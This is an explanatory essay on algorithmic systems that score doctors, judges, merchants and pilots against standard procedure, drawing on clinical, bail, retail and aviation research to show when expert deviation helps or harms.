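# AI systems that score experts against standard procedure: effects on practice and how to protect justified deviation

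## What it means to score an expert against a norm

Hospitals, airlines, courts and employers increasingly use software to compare what a professional did with a standard of correct practice, called the norm. A deviation is any action that differs from the norm, whether or not it was a mistake, and a conformity score measures how closely an action matches the norm. Scoring catches real errors, but it can also pressure experts to abandon deviations that were right for the case, because errors and justified deviations often look the same in the record. Most of the research comes from medicine, and much of it concerns prescriptions.

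*Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case, a Dutch trial of software that compared patients' treatment for atrial fibrillation with the national guideline for general practitioners. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. The guideline recommended an anticoagulant, a drug such as warfarin that slows clotting, for patients above a certain stroke risk. When a patient's treatment differed from the guideline, the software showed a flag in a small window on the doctor's screen. Some doctors had to type a reason to decline the recommendation. They typed very few reasons, and some concerned patients who were already taking warfarin, which the software had failed to detect.

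Those doctors had followed the guideline all along. Scoring is harder when a doctor departs from it for a reason that can't be entered in the record. Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2013) described such a gap in the trial's protocol, *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation*. Bleeding at the back of the eye matters to the decision to prescribe an anticoagulant, but the practices' record system had no code for it. A doctor who withheld the drug because of such a bleed would be flagged and have no code to clear the flag. Under the protocol, a doctor who cited a contraindication was still expected to update the record.

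### Where the norm comes from

The Dutch norm was a written guideline that the researchers turned into steps a computer could run: look for contraindications, add up points for stroke risk, derive the recommended drug, and compare it with the drug the patient takes. Anyone can read a written rule and argue with it, but turning it into code still involves choices. The guideline gave no cut-off for severe kidney or liver failure, so the programmers had to pick one. The rule also changes when the guideline is revised. The trial's protocol used an older risk scale, but the trial itself used a newer one from the revised guideline. A 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no other risk factor scores 1 on the older scale, which called for an antiplatelet drug, and 3 on the newer, which calls for an anticoagulant. Prescribing her an antiplatelet drug would have conformed to the older version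 but not the newer one.

A learned norm comes from records of past practice. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, trained a model on 2,878 heart-surgery patients whom a Pittsburgh teaching hospital treated between 2002 and 2004. Given a patient's condition *x*, the model estimates the probability that doctors there would take an action *y*, such as ordering a laboratory test or giving a drug. The score is then

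1 − P(*y* | *x*)

so an action that doctors took with 95% of similar patients scores 0.05, and one they took with 2% scores 0.98. Nobody has to write the rules, and the model can cover decisions that no guideline mentions. What it measures, however, is rarity. When a panel of critical-care specialists reviewed 222 of the resulting alerts, they judged between 25% and 66% of them worth raising, and the 66% applied to the strongest outliers. A third of even the most unusual decisions gave no good cause for an alert.

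More recently, developers have used large language models to judge clinicians' decisions. The model reads the clinician's note and compares it with accepted practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, studies one such system, AI Consult, in Kenyan clinics. Because the model can read free text, the eye bleed no longer needs a code, provided the doctor wrote it down. But the norm becomes harder to state, because it is some mixture of guidelines and training text. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most of that text comes from high-income health systems, whose diseases and resources differ from Kenya's.

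### What the score is for

A score can serve as advice, which the expert may read or ignore; as an alert, which interrupts the work; as an audit, which compares people or institutions afterwards; or as a basis for pay or discipline. The calculation can be identical in all four uses, but they differ in how much the expert stands to lose by deviating and in whether the person reading the score can still find out why the expert deviated.

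When the software only gives advice, a mistaken flag, like the one for the patient whose warfarin it missed, does almost no harm, but a correct flag may do almost no good either. The Dutch software displayed its notice 3,848 times, and doctors opened it 188 times, about 5%. At the end of the study, 55% of patients in the practices with the software had treatment that matched the guideline, compared with 50% in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

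An alert is harder to ignore. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. One alert, meant to keep doctors from combining warfarin with a common antibiotic, came close to a "hard stop", a screen the doctor cannot get past. It delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

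An audit counts the missed warfarin as one failure in a percentage, which is read by a manager, insurer or inspector who has never met the patient. In *A pilot qualitative study to explore stakeholder opinions regarding prescribing quality indicators*, a diabetologist complained that outside bodies expect a 100% score for prescribing metformin, the standard diabetes drug, and treat 80% as very bad, even though side effects, contraindications and refusals can all be good reasons not to prescribe it. Airlines audit in a similar way when they review flight recordings.

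Once money or standing depends on the score, an expert who deviates loses out even when the deviation was right, unless the scheme accepts the reason. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reproduces the list of reasons accepted by the incentive scheme for Scottish general practices, which includes terminal illness, extreme frailty, allergy and a patient's recorded refusal of treatment. A doctor with an unusual reason that is not on the list loses out, and so is tempted to game the score, which means raising it without improving the work.

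### What a conformity score leaves out

Whether an action follows the norm is separate from whether it was good for the case, so there are four possible combinations. The examples come from the anticoagulant rule.

| | Good for the case | Bad for the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Conforming** | The doctor prescribes the drug to a high-risk patient who tolerates it | The doctor prescribes it to a patient with an uncoded eye bleed |
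| **Deviating** | The doctor withholds it from the patient with the eye bleed | The doctor withholds it in the false belief that the patient does not need it |

A conformity score measures how often an expert follows the norm, but not whether following it or deviating from it was right in each case. In a hypothetical example, two doctors each treat 100 patients and follow the guideline with 80, so both score 80%. The first deviates 20 times, always for a good reason, and all 100 patients get the right care. The second applies the guideline to 20 patients it does not fit and mistakenly departs from it with 20 others, so only 60 get the right care.

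Suppose a manager raises both doctors' conformity to 100%. The second doctor no longer makes the 20 mistaken departures, so the number of well-treated patients rises from 60 to 80. The first doctor no longer makes the 20 good departures, so the number falls from 100 to 80. With full conformity, every doctor treats well only the patients the norm fits, regardless of skill.

Designers can try to make the score distinguish justified deviations from mistakes, but the result depends on how they count them. Heart-attack patients should receive aspirin on admission unless they are allergic to it. Suppose seven of ten patients get aspirin, one is allergic and rightly does not, and the doctor forgets the other two. The score is 70% if the allergic patient counts as a failure, 78% (seven of nine) if that patient is left out, and 80% if withholding the aspirin counts as correct care. *Lessons learned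 in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* objects that leaving such patients out denies the clinician credit for an important decision. The last two methods also depend on someone knowing about the allergy.

Reviewers can go back through charts and judge whether each override, meaning a decision to act against a system's recommendation or flag, was appropriate. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* summarizes a systematic review which found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, and that 29% to 100% of overrides were appropriate. It is therefore hard to tell from an override rate alone whether the experts or the alerts were at fault.

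### How variation became a problem to solve

Scoring presupposes that differences between experts are suspect, an idea with a history in medicine. *Attributing practice variation by its sources* dates research on such differences to 1937, when J. Alison Glover recorded unexplained variation in how often British schoolchildren had their tonsils out. The physician John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn made the subject famous with *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973). They used records covering the whole population of Vermont and found wide differences between neighbouring communities in resources, use of services and spending.

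The most striking example was again tonsil removal. Mahar recounts in *Braveheart*, a profile of Wennberg, that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, against 20% in neighbouring Waterbury. The towns were very similar, so a difference in medical need was implausible. Places with more surgeons and hospital beds had more operations. Wennberg and Gittelsohn could not tell whether Stowe's doctors operated too much or Waterbury's too little, because few studies had compared the outcomes.

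Wennberg later called such differences unwarranted, meaning that neither patients' illness nor their preferences explain them. Differences that the case or the client's preferences do explain are warranted. Differences due to real uncertainty about what works are also warranted, though this is contested. Doctors defended the tonsil figures as inevitable when nobody knew the right rate, and Wennberg replied in 1977 that this defence, "while explaining the past, cannot justify the future". The two positions are compatible if uncertainty excuses a difference only until a trial settles the question.

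*Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* points out that Wennberg's method labels as "unwarranted" whatever variation remains after the analyst has accounted for illness and preference. If the data omit a good reason for a deviation, like the eye bleed, the deviation counts as unwarranted. National atlases of variation have the same problem, since they mostly report rates by area and, according to *From data to practice change*, rarely examine whether the differences reflect patients' needs.

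The example of Stowe and Waterbury also shows that a learned norm can measure how common an operation is, but not whether a particular child should have it. A model that knew only the child's town would give a tonsillectomy a score of 0.30 if it had learned from Stowe's records and 0.80 if it had learned from Waterbury's.

### The case for scoring and the case against

The best argument for scoring is that a mistaken expert feels just as sure as a justified one. A doctor who withholds an anticoagulant because of an eye bleed and one who wrongly thinks the patient does not need it will both defend the decision, so their confidence doesn't show which decision is justified. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, a study of diabetes and cardiovascular care, found that physicians departed from guidelines most often because they wrongly assumed the patient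 did not need the drug. Anticoagulants cut the risk of stroke by about 60%, but only about half of patients with atrial fibrillation receive the treatment that guidelines call for.

Good evidence also spreads slowly on its own. In *Education of healthcare professionals to improve guideline adherence in atrial fibrillation*, a 2025 trial, treatment matched European recommendations on stroke prevention for 61% of patients and on control of heart rhythm for 21%. After a teaching programme for the staff, the stroke figure was 67.5%, against 60.9% in the comparison group, a difference within the range of chance. Variation between doctors also raises a question of fairness. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) observe that, for more than fifty years, the treatment a person gets for a given illness has depended heavily on which doctor they see. Detecting this requires measurement across many consultations,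 because a patient cannot see it from within one.

The best argument against scoring accepts all of this. Suppose the norm is right for nine patients in ten. The tenth is the one who most needs an expert's judgement, and also the one whom pressure to conform can harm. The incentives also favour conforming, because a doctor who harms a patient by following the norm keeps a clean score, while one who helps a patient by deviating has to explain a lower one. Over the years, experts who defer to the norm may lose the ability to do the task unaided (deskilling). Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, favour standardizing care with AI because it can set a minimum level of quality, but they also warn that it could shift authority from clinicians to the developers of algorithms or the leaders of organizations.

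Scoring experts against a norm can also slow innovation, because norms improve when somebody departs from them and turns out to be right. In the 1930s and 1940s half of American children had their tonsils out, and paediatricians were prominent among those who pressed for fewer operations. A score based on the habits of the 1940s would have counted against those paediatricians in every town where the operation was usual. Homogenization, a fall in the range of methods in use, removes the comparisons that would reveal a better one. Hodgson, Burton-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation*, accept that innovation and learning require some variation, though they report that low levels are generally thought best.

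Clinicians tend to hold both views. Cook, Pencille and colleagues (2018), in *Practice variation and practice guidelines*, surveyed 250 clinicians in the United States. Of those who answered the question, 88% wanted substantially less variation between clinicians, and 64% agreed that relevant differences between clinical situations justify most of it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for scoring concerns bad deviations and the argument against it concerns good ones. The case for scoring a given task therefore depends largely on how many deviations of each kind occur.

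### Which studies exist

Few studies count justified deviations. More commonly, studies test advice or alerts and report whether adherence rose, which makes the conformity score the measure of success. Such a study would record the loss of a justified deviation as an improvement. Arts and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their trial, noting that perfect adherence is undesirable because most guidelines do not account for patients with several illnesses. Of the 36 hospital studies that Hodgson and colleagues reviewed, 30 reported positive effects, but only 18 measured variation and only one randomized the intervention.

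Studies in which experts judge individual deviations are less common, and they often don't test the system in practice. Hauskrecht and colleagues, for example, generated their alerts from archived records, so no doctor had to respond to one. Trials that follow patients' health are rarer still, and studies of AI systems whose scores block an expert's action or affect the expert's pay or standing are the rarest. Much of the evidence on enforcement therefore comes from older work on checklists, flight monitoring and payment schemes that didn't involve AI.

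Even simple evidence on why experts deviate is hard to collect. The Dutch trial was designed to gather doctors' reasons for deviating and have a committee judge whether they were legitimate. After 240 working days, with 39 doctors taking part, it had produced one usable reason.

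## Deciding which variation to reduce

A hospital or court needs to know whether cases turn out better or worse when its experts deviate from standard procedure, but it can often manage without knowing why they deviate.

### The break-even rule

Call an override good if the case goes better than it would have gone under the norm, and bad if it goes worse. Suppose a good override gains *g* on average and a bad one loses *l*, in whatever unit the institution cares about, such as money or strokes avoided. If a share *p* of the overrides is good, the average override is worth

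*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

which is above zero when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If a good override gains twice what a bad one loses (*g* = 2, *l* = 1), the threshold is one third, so experts could be wrong in six overrides out of ten and their discretion would still do more good than harm. If a bad override loses twice what a good one gains, the threshold rises to two thirds. Knowing that experts are usually wrong when they override is therefore not enough to decide whether to limit their discretion, which also requires at least rough estimates of *g* and *l*. For medication alerts, nearly all of the 29% to 100% range of appropriate overrides is above one third, but about half of it is below two thirds.

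The rule compares only two policies, free overriding and a complete ban. Most institutions have choices in between, and there the overall average can mislead. In a hypothetical hospital with *g* = 2 and *l* = 1, doctors override an alert 200 times:

| Type of case | Overrides | Good | Bad | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 120 | 20 | 100 | −60 |
| Several illnesses at once | 80 | 60 | 20 | +100 |
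| All cases | 200 | 80 | 120 | +40 |

Banning overrides only in routine cases would raise the value from 40 to 100, even though it would also stop 20 good overrides. Banning them in all cases would reduce the value to 0. A manager who looked only at the overall figures would leave discretion alone, because 40% of the overrides are good, which is enough to pass the test. The same arithmetic works if the rows are individual doctors instead of types of case.

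### Which norm the experts depart from

Whether deviations look harmful depends partly on where the institution sets the norm. Cuddy and Currie (2026), in *Rules versus Discretion*, followed American adolescents after their first diagnosis of anxiety, depression or a related disorder. No software scored their doctors, who were free to ignore the written guidelines. The 2022 revision of the longer working paper, *Rules vs. Discretion* (Cuddy and Currie, 2020), covers 45,223 privately insured children whose first mental-health claim came between the ages of 10 and 17.

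Prescriptions could be judged against two norms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, has approved very few drugs for these conditions in children, partly because companies have little reason to pay for trials in children once a drug is off patent. Professional societies publish looser guidelines that accept some unapproved drugs. Cuddy and Currie sorted first prescriptions into FDA-approved drugs, "grey-area" drugs that only the professional guidelines supported, and "red-flag" drugs that neither norm supported, such as antipsychotics. Of the 8,188 children who received a drug within three months, 21% got an approved one, 54% a grey-area one and 24% a red-flag one.

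A plain comparison of the three groups would mislead, because sicker children are more likely to get red-flag drugs. Cuddy and Currie therefore relied on local habits. Two similar children may get different drugs because doctors in one area favour antipsychotics and doctors in another rarely use them. Differences in treatment that come from local habit should have little to do with how ill a particular child is. The method would fail if families with strong views about medication clustered in the same places, which the researchers think unlikely for a first episode. They estimated these results over two years:

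| First drug | Emergency or hospital visit | Total health care cost | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-approved | 26.8% | $9,656 | 3.8% |
| Grey-area | 18.6% | $1,745 | 4.9% |
| Red-flag | 33.6% | $9,557 | 5.7% |

The evidence against red-flag prescribing is fairly strong. Such prescribing raised costs and visits at every follow-up. It also raised self-harm, clearly in the first year and less clearly by the second. The estimates for approved drugs are much less precise. Those drugs lowered self-harm during the first year, but the effect was no longer clear at two years.

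If a conformity score for these doctors used FDA approval as the norm, 79% of the prescriptions would count as deviations. About two thirds of those would be grey-area prescriptions, which were associated with the lowest costs and the fewest visits. If the score used the professional guideline, 24% would count as deviations, and those did worse than other prescriptions on all three outcomes. A manager using the stricter norm, FDA approval, would press doctors to give up deviations that mostly did well, unless short-term self-harm counted for much more than everything else. It reasonably might, since the FDA watches self-harm closely when it approves these drugs.

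The researchers changed their definition of a red-flag drug between drafts. According to *Treatment That Follows Guidelines Improves Outcomes in Adolescent Mental Illness* (2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, the first draft counted a drug as red-flag if it lacked either FDA approval or a recommendation as first-line treatment. By that definition, 46% of the adolescents on medication had received a red-flag drug. The first draft found that red-flag drugs more than doubled costs, and it had no separate category that could show the good results of grey-area prescribing.

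The evidence on adult depression is similar. Currie and MacLeod, in *Understanding Doctor Decision Making*, linked the prescribing habits of American doctors to their patients' emergency visits and hospital stays. Patients respond differently to each of the 33 antidepressant molecules, so doctors often have to find the right one by trial and error. Patients did better when their doctor used a wider range of drugs, but only if the doctor was skilled. When doctors departed from loose professional guidelines for switching patients between drugs, patients did worse regardless of the doctor's skill.

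Currie and MacLeod explain the difference with a model in which the doctor learns from each trial. A doctor who reads a patient's condition accurately can tell whether a new drug is working, and so learns from trying it. A doctor who reads it badly learns little, while the patient still bears the risks of the experiment. The findings are associations, and doctors who vary their prescriptions may differ in other ways too. Still, both studies favour a norm that sets a permitted range over one that names a single correct drug, because variety within the range did no harm on average and some good when the doctor was skilled.

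### Judging overrides when some outcomes are missing

Every child in the insurance data had a recorded outcome. In many other settings, the expert's decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. For example, an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with this problem in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

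One study examined a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where software adds up points for facts such as age and past arrests, then recommends release or detention. By law, the judge may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. The judge may override the recommendation for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and overrode the recommendation in 18% of them. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the software would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have detained.

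When a judge detains somebody whom the software would have released, the court can't check that decision against an outcome, because nobody finds out what the person would have done. If the judge instead releases somebody against the software's recommendation, the court later finds out whether that person misses a hearing or is arrested again.

Judges also differ in leniency. One who releases only the safest-looking 70% of defendants should see less misconduct among them than one who releases 95%, even if both judge risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that group with the 85% the software scored as safest. But the judge had jailed some of the people in the software's group, so their outcomes were missing.

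Judges rotate through shifts on the court's rota, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get their judge more or less by chance. As a result, different judges see similar defendants.

1. Take all defendants whose risk score falls below some cutoff. The judges released different shares of this group.
2. If one judge had released everybody in it, that judge's record would show the misconduct rate of the whole group. Because chance allocated the defendants, the rate would hold for the other judges' defendants as well.
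3. Where no judge released everybody, plot each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at 100% release. No outcome is missing there, so this is the rate the software would have had if it had released exactly this group.
4. Repeat this at many cutoffs to get the software's misconduct rate at each release rate, and subtract it from each judge's own.

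The difference is the net effect of a judge's good and bad overrides, so nobody has to classify each one. It corresponds to *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* in the break-even rule, with the sign reversed because misconduct is a harm.

The estimated share of judges who do worse than the software depends heavily on random assignment. When Angelova and colleagues did without it, assuming first the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

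In an analysis based on random assignment, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the software. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Misconduct was 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released every defendant. So on average, the people the judges detained were safer than those they released.

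The comparison requires that the line give the right value at 100% release and that judges aim at the outcome the researchers measure. The results barely changed when the researchers drew the line in other ways. The second assumption is fair for bail, because the law gives judges one aim and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. It would be a poor assumption for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. It would often fail in medicine too, because a doctor may withhold a drug at the patient's request, which a measure based on strokes alone would record as a mistake.

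Studies in other fields support the same conclusion. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation by Abaluck and colleagues (2021), which found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many physicians' choices were no better than random. Some departures may have had good reasons that were not recorded, such as the eye bleed that has no code, but such reasons would have to be very common for the average departure to be justified. Angelova and colleagues also cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires.

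### Which experts override well

An estimated 10% of the bail judges did better than the software. The standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The differences between judges still seem to be real, because judges who did well in the earlier half of their cases tended to do well in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64.

These better judges were hard to identify from facts an employer has on file. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict who they were, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. A judge's override rate did not predict performance either, so a conformity score that counted overrides would have given the best and worst judges similar marks.

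The researchers then looked for what the better judges were doing differently. They trained one model to predict the better judges' decisions and another to predict the other judges' decisions, using only the facts available to the software. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the software. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The two groups therefore differed in the part of their decisions that the recorded facts could not predict. A norm learned from these judges' records would treat that part as deviation, so it would penalize the better judges for the source of their advantage.

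Some of this extra information, such as notes on homelessness or mental illness, was on the paper report that every judge had. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, which predicted little. They also overreacted to events, becoming more likely to detain low-risk people after a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race higher than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. This evidence on why some judges did better is suggestive, but a court could use it to train judges, which may be preferable to forbidding overrides.

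Differences in skill can make a uniform standard harmful, even when everyone has the same information. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who differ in how well they detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Angelova and colleagues cite this study among work showing that strict guidelines can do harm when ability varies.

The stronger radiologist ranks the images well. The 20 most suspicious contain 18 of the pneumonias, and the next 30 contain the other 2. The weaker radiologist's 20 most suspicious contain only 10, the next 30 contain 8, and the last 2 are among the images that looked clear. The total cost of errors depends on how many cases each of them diagnoses:

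| | Diagnoses 20 | Diagnoses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger radiologist** | 18 | 30 |
| **Weaker radiologist** | 90 | 48 |

The weaker radiologist does better by diagnosing pneumonia more often, because they rank patients less accurately, which leaves many pneumonias further down their list, and each missed case adds a lot to the loss. If both radiologists choose the rate that suits them, the loss is 66. A norm that makes both diagnose 20 raises it to 108, and one that makes both diagnose 50 raises it to 78. An auditor who saw one radiologist diagnosing two and a half times as often as the other would probably call the difference unwarranted and press them towards the same rate. That would not fix the underlying problem, which is the weaker radiologist's accuracy, but training could improve it.

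### Which cases reward discretion

Discretion can also be profitable for some types of case and not for others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested this at a car parts retailer whose software recommended which products to drop from which stores. Merchants could overrule it and keep a product on the shelf. For each product in the experiment, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Of the studies discussed here, this comes closest to enforcement, because the company ignored the merchants' decisions in the chosen stores.

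Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they increased profits on products in the growth stage. The losses came from mature and declining products. The retailer would have made more money by banning overrides only on those products than by banning or allowing all overrides. Overrides probably helped with growth-stage products because the software had little sales history to learn from, while merchants may have known something about demand that the data did not yet show.

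Doctors seem to treat guidelines in a similar way when they are the patients. Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow* describes a study by Finkelstein, Persson, Polyakova and Shapiro, who used records on the whole Swedish population to measure how often people followed 63 government guidelines on prescription drugs. The average patient followed them 54.4% of the time, and people with a doctor in the family 50.6%. Doctors followed them even less often. Higher income does not explain the gap, because other well-paid professionals tended to comply. Nor does a general taste for medicines, because doctors and their relatives were also less likely to take drugs that a guideline recommended. The gap was wider where the evidence behind a guideline was weak.

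The researchers favor the explanation that informed people adapt the guideline to their own case. If so, the deviations occur mostly where a designer would want them. But the study did not measure whether the doctors and their families were healthier as a result. The adherence gap between them and other patients is also only about 4 points, while ordinary patients depart from the guidelines almost half the time, so expert knowledge can explain very little of the non-adherence in the population.

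The gap was widest for antibiotics, at about 6 points, and this case shows a weakness in the break-even rule. Swedish guidelines tell doctors to start with an antibiotic that targets a narrow range of bacteria, partly to slow the spread of resistance. A doctor who takes a broader drug may recover faster, while everyone else bears a small part of the harm from resistance. The override is good if only the patient counts, but it may be bad once *l* includes the harm to others. Whoever sets up the test must decide whose gains and losses count, and experts and their clients will tend to count their own.

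### Testing discretion before restricting it

These results give good reason to doubt expert overrides in general, but equally good reason not to ban them all. An institution that wants less variation can test how well discretion works for each type of case and each person before restricting it.

1. **Fix the outcome and whose outcome it is.** It has to be something other than conformity, such as strokes or missed hearings. Where clients' preferences are a legitimate reason to deviate, the record has to include them, or the test will count them as errors.

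2. **Run the norm silently at first.** The software records what it would have recommended, and the experts don't see it. This gives a baseline of how they decide unaided. They may decide differently once a recommendation can take some of the blame, which is the subject of a bail study by Albright.

3. **Sort the cases before looking at the results.** Useful dividing lines are how much evidence the norm rests on, how much history exists for the case, and whether the expert has information that the software lacks. If an analyst instead tries dozens of divisions afterwards, some will show a pattern by luck.

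4. **Use chance to make the comparison.** Courts and emergency departments often assign cases by rota, and the method from the bail study applies if the rota is genuinely blind to the case. Elsewhere, the institution can create the chance itself, as the retailer did, by following the norm in a small random share of sites. That is easier to justify for shelf space than for patients, where an expert would still need a way to stop a dangerous recommendation.

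5. **Apply the break-even rule to each type of case.** If only the net effect is available, its sign is enough. If reviewers have to judge overrides one by one, they should agree on rough values for *g* and *l* before they see the cases.

6. **Be slow to judge individuals.** The average bail judge had about 610 cases and released some 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone moves a judge's rate by about 1.6 percentage points either way, while the average gap between judges and software was 2.4. Angelova and colleagues considered most estimates for single judges too imprecise to rely on. Most professionals have fewer comparable cases than a bail judge. An institution can pull each person's estimate towards the group average when there is little data behind it, and then check whether the ranking holds up in later cases.

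7. **Restrict only where discretion fails, and repeat the test.** For a type of case where overrides do harm, the institution might require a second opinion, or train the people whose overrides go wrong. Where overrides do well, it can leave them alone and study them as candidates for a change in the norm. A revised norm changes both *g* and *l*, so an old result may no longer hold. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a more sophisticated model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

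## Separating fixed steps from open ones: checklists in aviation and surgery

A prescription or a bail ruling is a single decision that either matches the norm or doesn't, but a flight or an operation consists of hundreds of steps, and a rule that suits one step can do harm at another. Whoever writes the norm therefore has to decide which steps an expert must never vary and which to leave to judgement. Aviation has worked on this for about ninety years, and surgery borrowed its approach. The evidence covers plain checklists, a cockpit computer that displays them, and human observers who watch crews at work, but not an AI that enforces a procedure.

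### How a cockpit checklist works

On October 30, 1935, Boeing's Model 299, a four-engined bomber, crashed on take-off at Wright Field in Ohio during a US Army competition. It had been the clear favourite, and Schamel, in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About*, recalls talk of an order for between 185 and 220 aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, ruled out structural failure and faults in the engines or automatic pilot. The rudder and elevator controls were locked, so the pilot could not control the plane. Crews lock these controls to prevent wind damage while an aircraft is parked, and have to release them before take-off.

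According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist*, the crew was very experienced, and the accident led to the pilot's checklist. Army pilots wrote short lists of things to confirm at set points such as take-off and landing. The lists covered things that every pilot knew how to do but might forget, and were not meant to teach anyone to fly the bomber.

People still die from the same kind of omission. In August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and 156 people died. The crew had not run the checklist that would have caught the error. That type of airliner cannot take off safely with its flaps and slats retracted, so no captain could have had a good reason to skip the step.

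Accidents of this kind led Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a NASA report, to study how airline crews use the normal checklist, the one for routine flights. At many airlines, the pilots first set up the cockpit from memory. Then one read out each item, and the other looked at the switch or gauge and answered with its actual state. The list was a second check on work already done, so an accident required both a failure of memory and a failure of checking. At some other airlines, pilots used the list as instructions, reading each item and then doing it. If they skipped a line, they also skipped the action, and no second check would catch the omission.

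The second check works only if pilots look at what they are checking. Degani and Wiener found that some pilots ran several items together or answered from habit without looking at the instrument. They also examined how pressure to depart on time affects the way crews use the list. In their later journal article, *Cockpit Checklists*, they observed that accident investigators often cite misuse or non-use of the normal checklist as a major contributing factor.

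A checklist that crews rush through should probably be shorter, but specialists disagree about what to cut. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991), a non-profit safety body, described two approaches. Under the engineering approach, a list meant to verify that the aircraft is set up correctly should include every item. Under the human-performance approach, it should suit the capabilities and limits of the people reading it. The choice depends mainly on whether an extra item weakens the attention pilots give to the others. If it does, adding a minor item does some harm even when the item is correct.

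### Authority to deviate in an emergency

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. It also gives the pilot advance permission to deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, to the extent needed to meet the emergency. The pilot must send a written report only if the regulator, the FAA, asks for one.

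A captain who departs from a controller's clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new one, according to the FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2015). Section 121.557, which covers scheduled airlines, extends the emergency authority to the company's own operating procedures and requires every deviation to be reported within ten days of the captain's return to home base.

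Three parts of this arrangement would carry over to a system that scores experts. The rule specifies when deviation is allowed, limits how far it may go, and leaves the explanation until afterwards. Software that made an expert type a reason before proceeding would delay the expert when time matters most. A weakness of the arrangement is that the captain initially decides whether the situation is an emergency. The automatic report for airline captains compensates for this by giving someone else a chance to review each use of the authority. Under section 91.3 alone, many uses would leave no written account.

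### US Airways 1549: a checklist for the wrong altitude

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck Canada geese about 2,800 feet above the ground, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust. Three and a half minutes later the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed how the crew used their checklist.

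About ten seconds after the strike, the captain said he was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines cannot. Seven seconds later he called for the checklist for failure of both engines. It was the best match in the handbook, but Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where most of its aircraft usually fly and a crew has minutes to attempt a restart. The checklist was three pages long and had three parts. The first officer got through most of part 1, which included spending 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were too damaged to recover. The crew did not reach the instructions for landing on water.

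The crew also did not reach the checklist item for starting the auxiliary power unit. The captain had started it early, and it would have stayed off if he had followed the printed order. The NTSB judged that starting it early improved the outcome, because it guaranteed electrical power and kept the flight computers in the mode that protects against a stall.

If scored on conformity to the printed list, this crew would have received about a third of the marks, with one step recorded as out of order. The investigators concluded that the choice of checklist followed company procedure and that the out-of-order step was critical.

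The flight also shows the risk of relying on an expert's judgement under stress. The captain believed that he had held the recommended gliding speed, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft was slower for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall. That made it harder to slow the descent before touchdown and contributed to the fuselage damage. The NTSB attributed the error partly to workload and stress. The recommended speed was in part 2 of the checklist, which the crew had no time to start.

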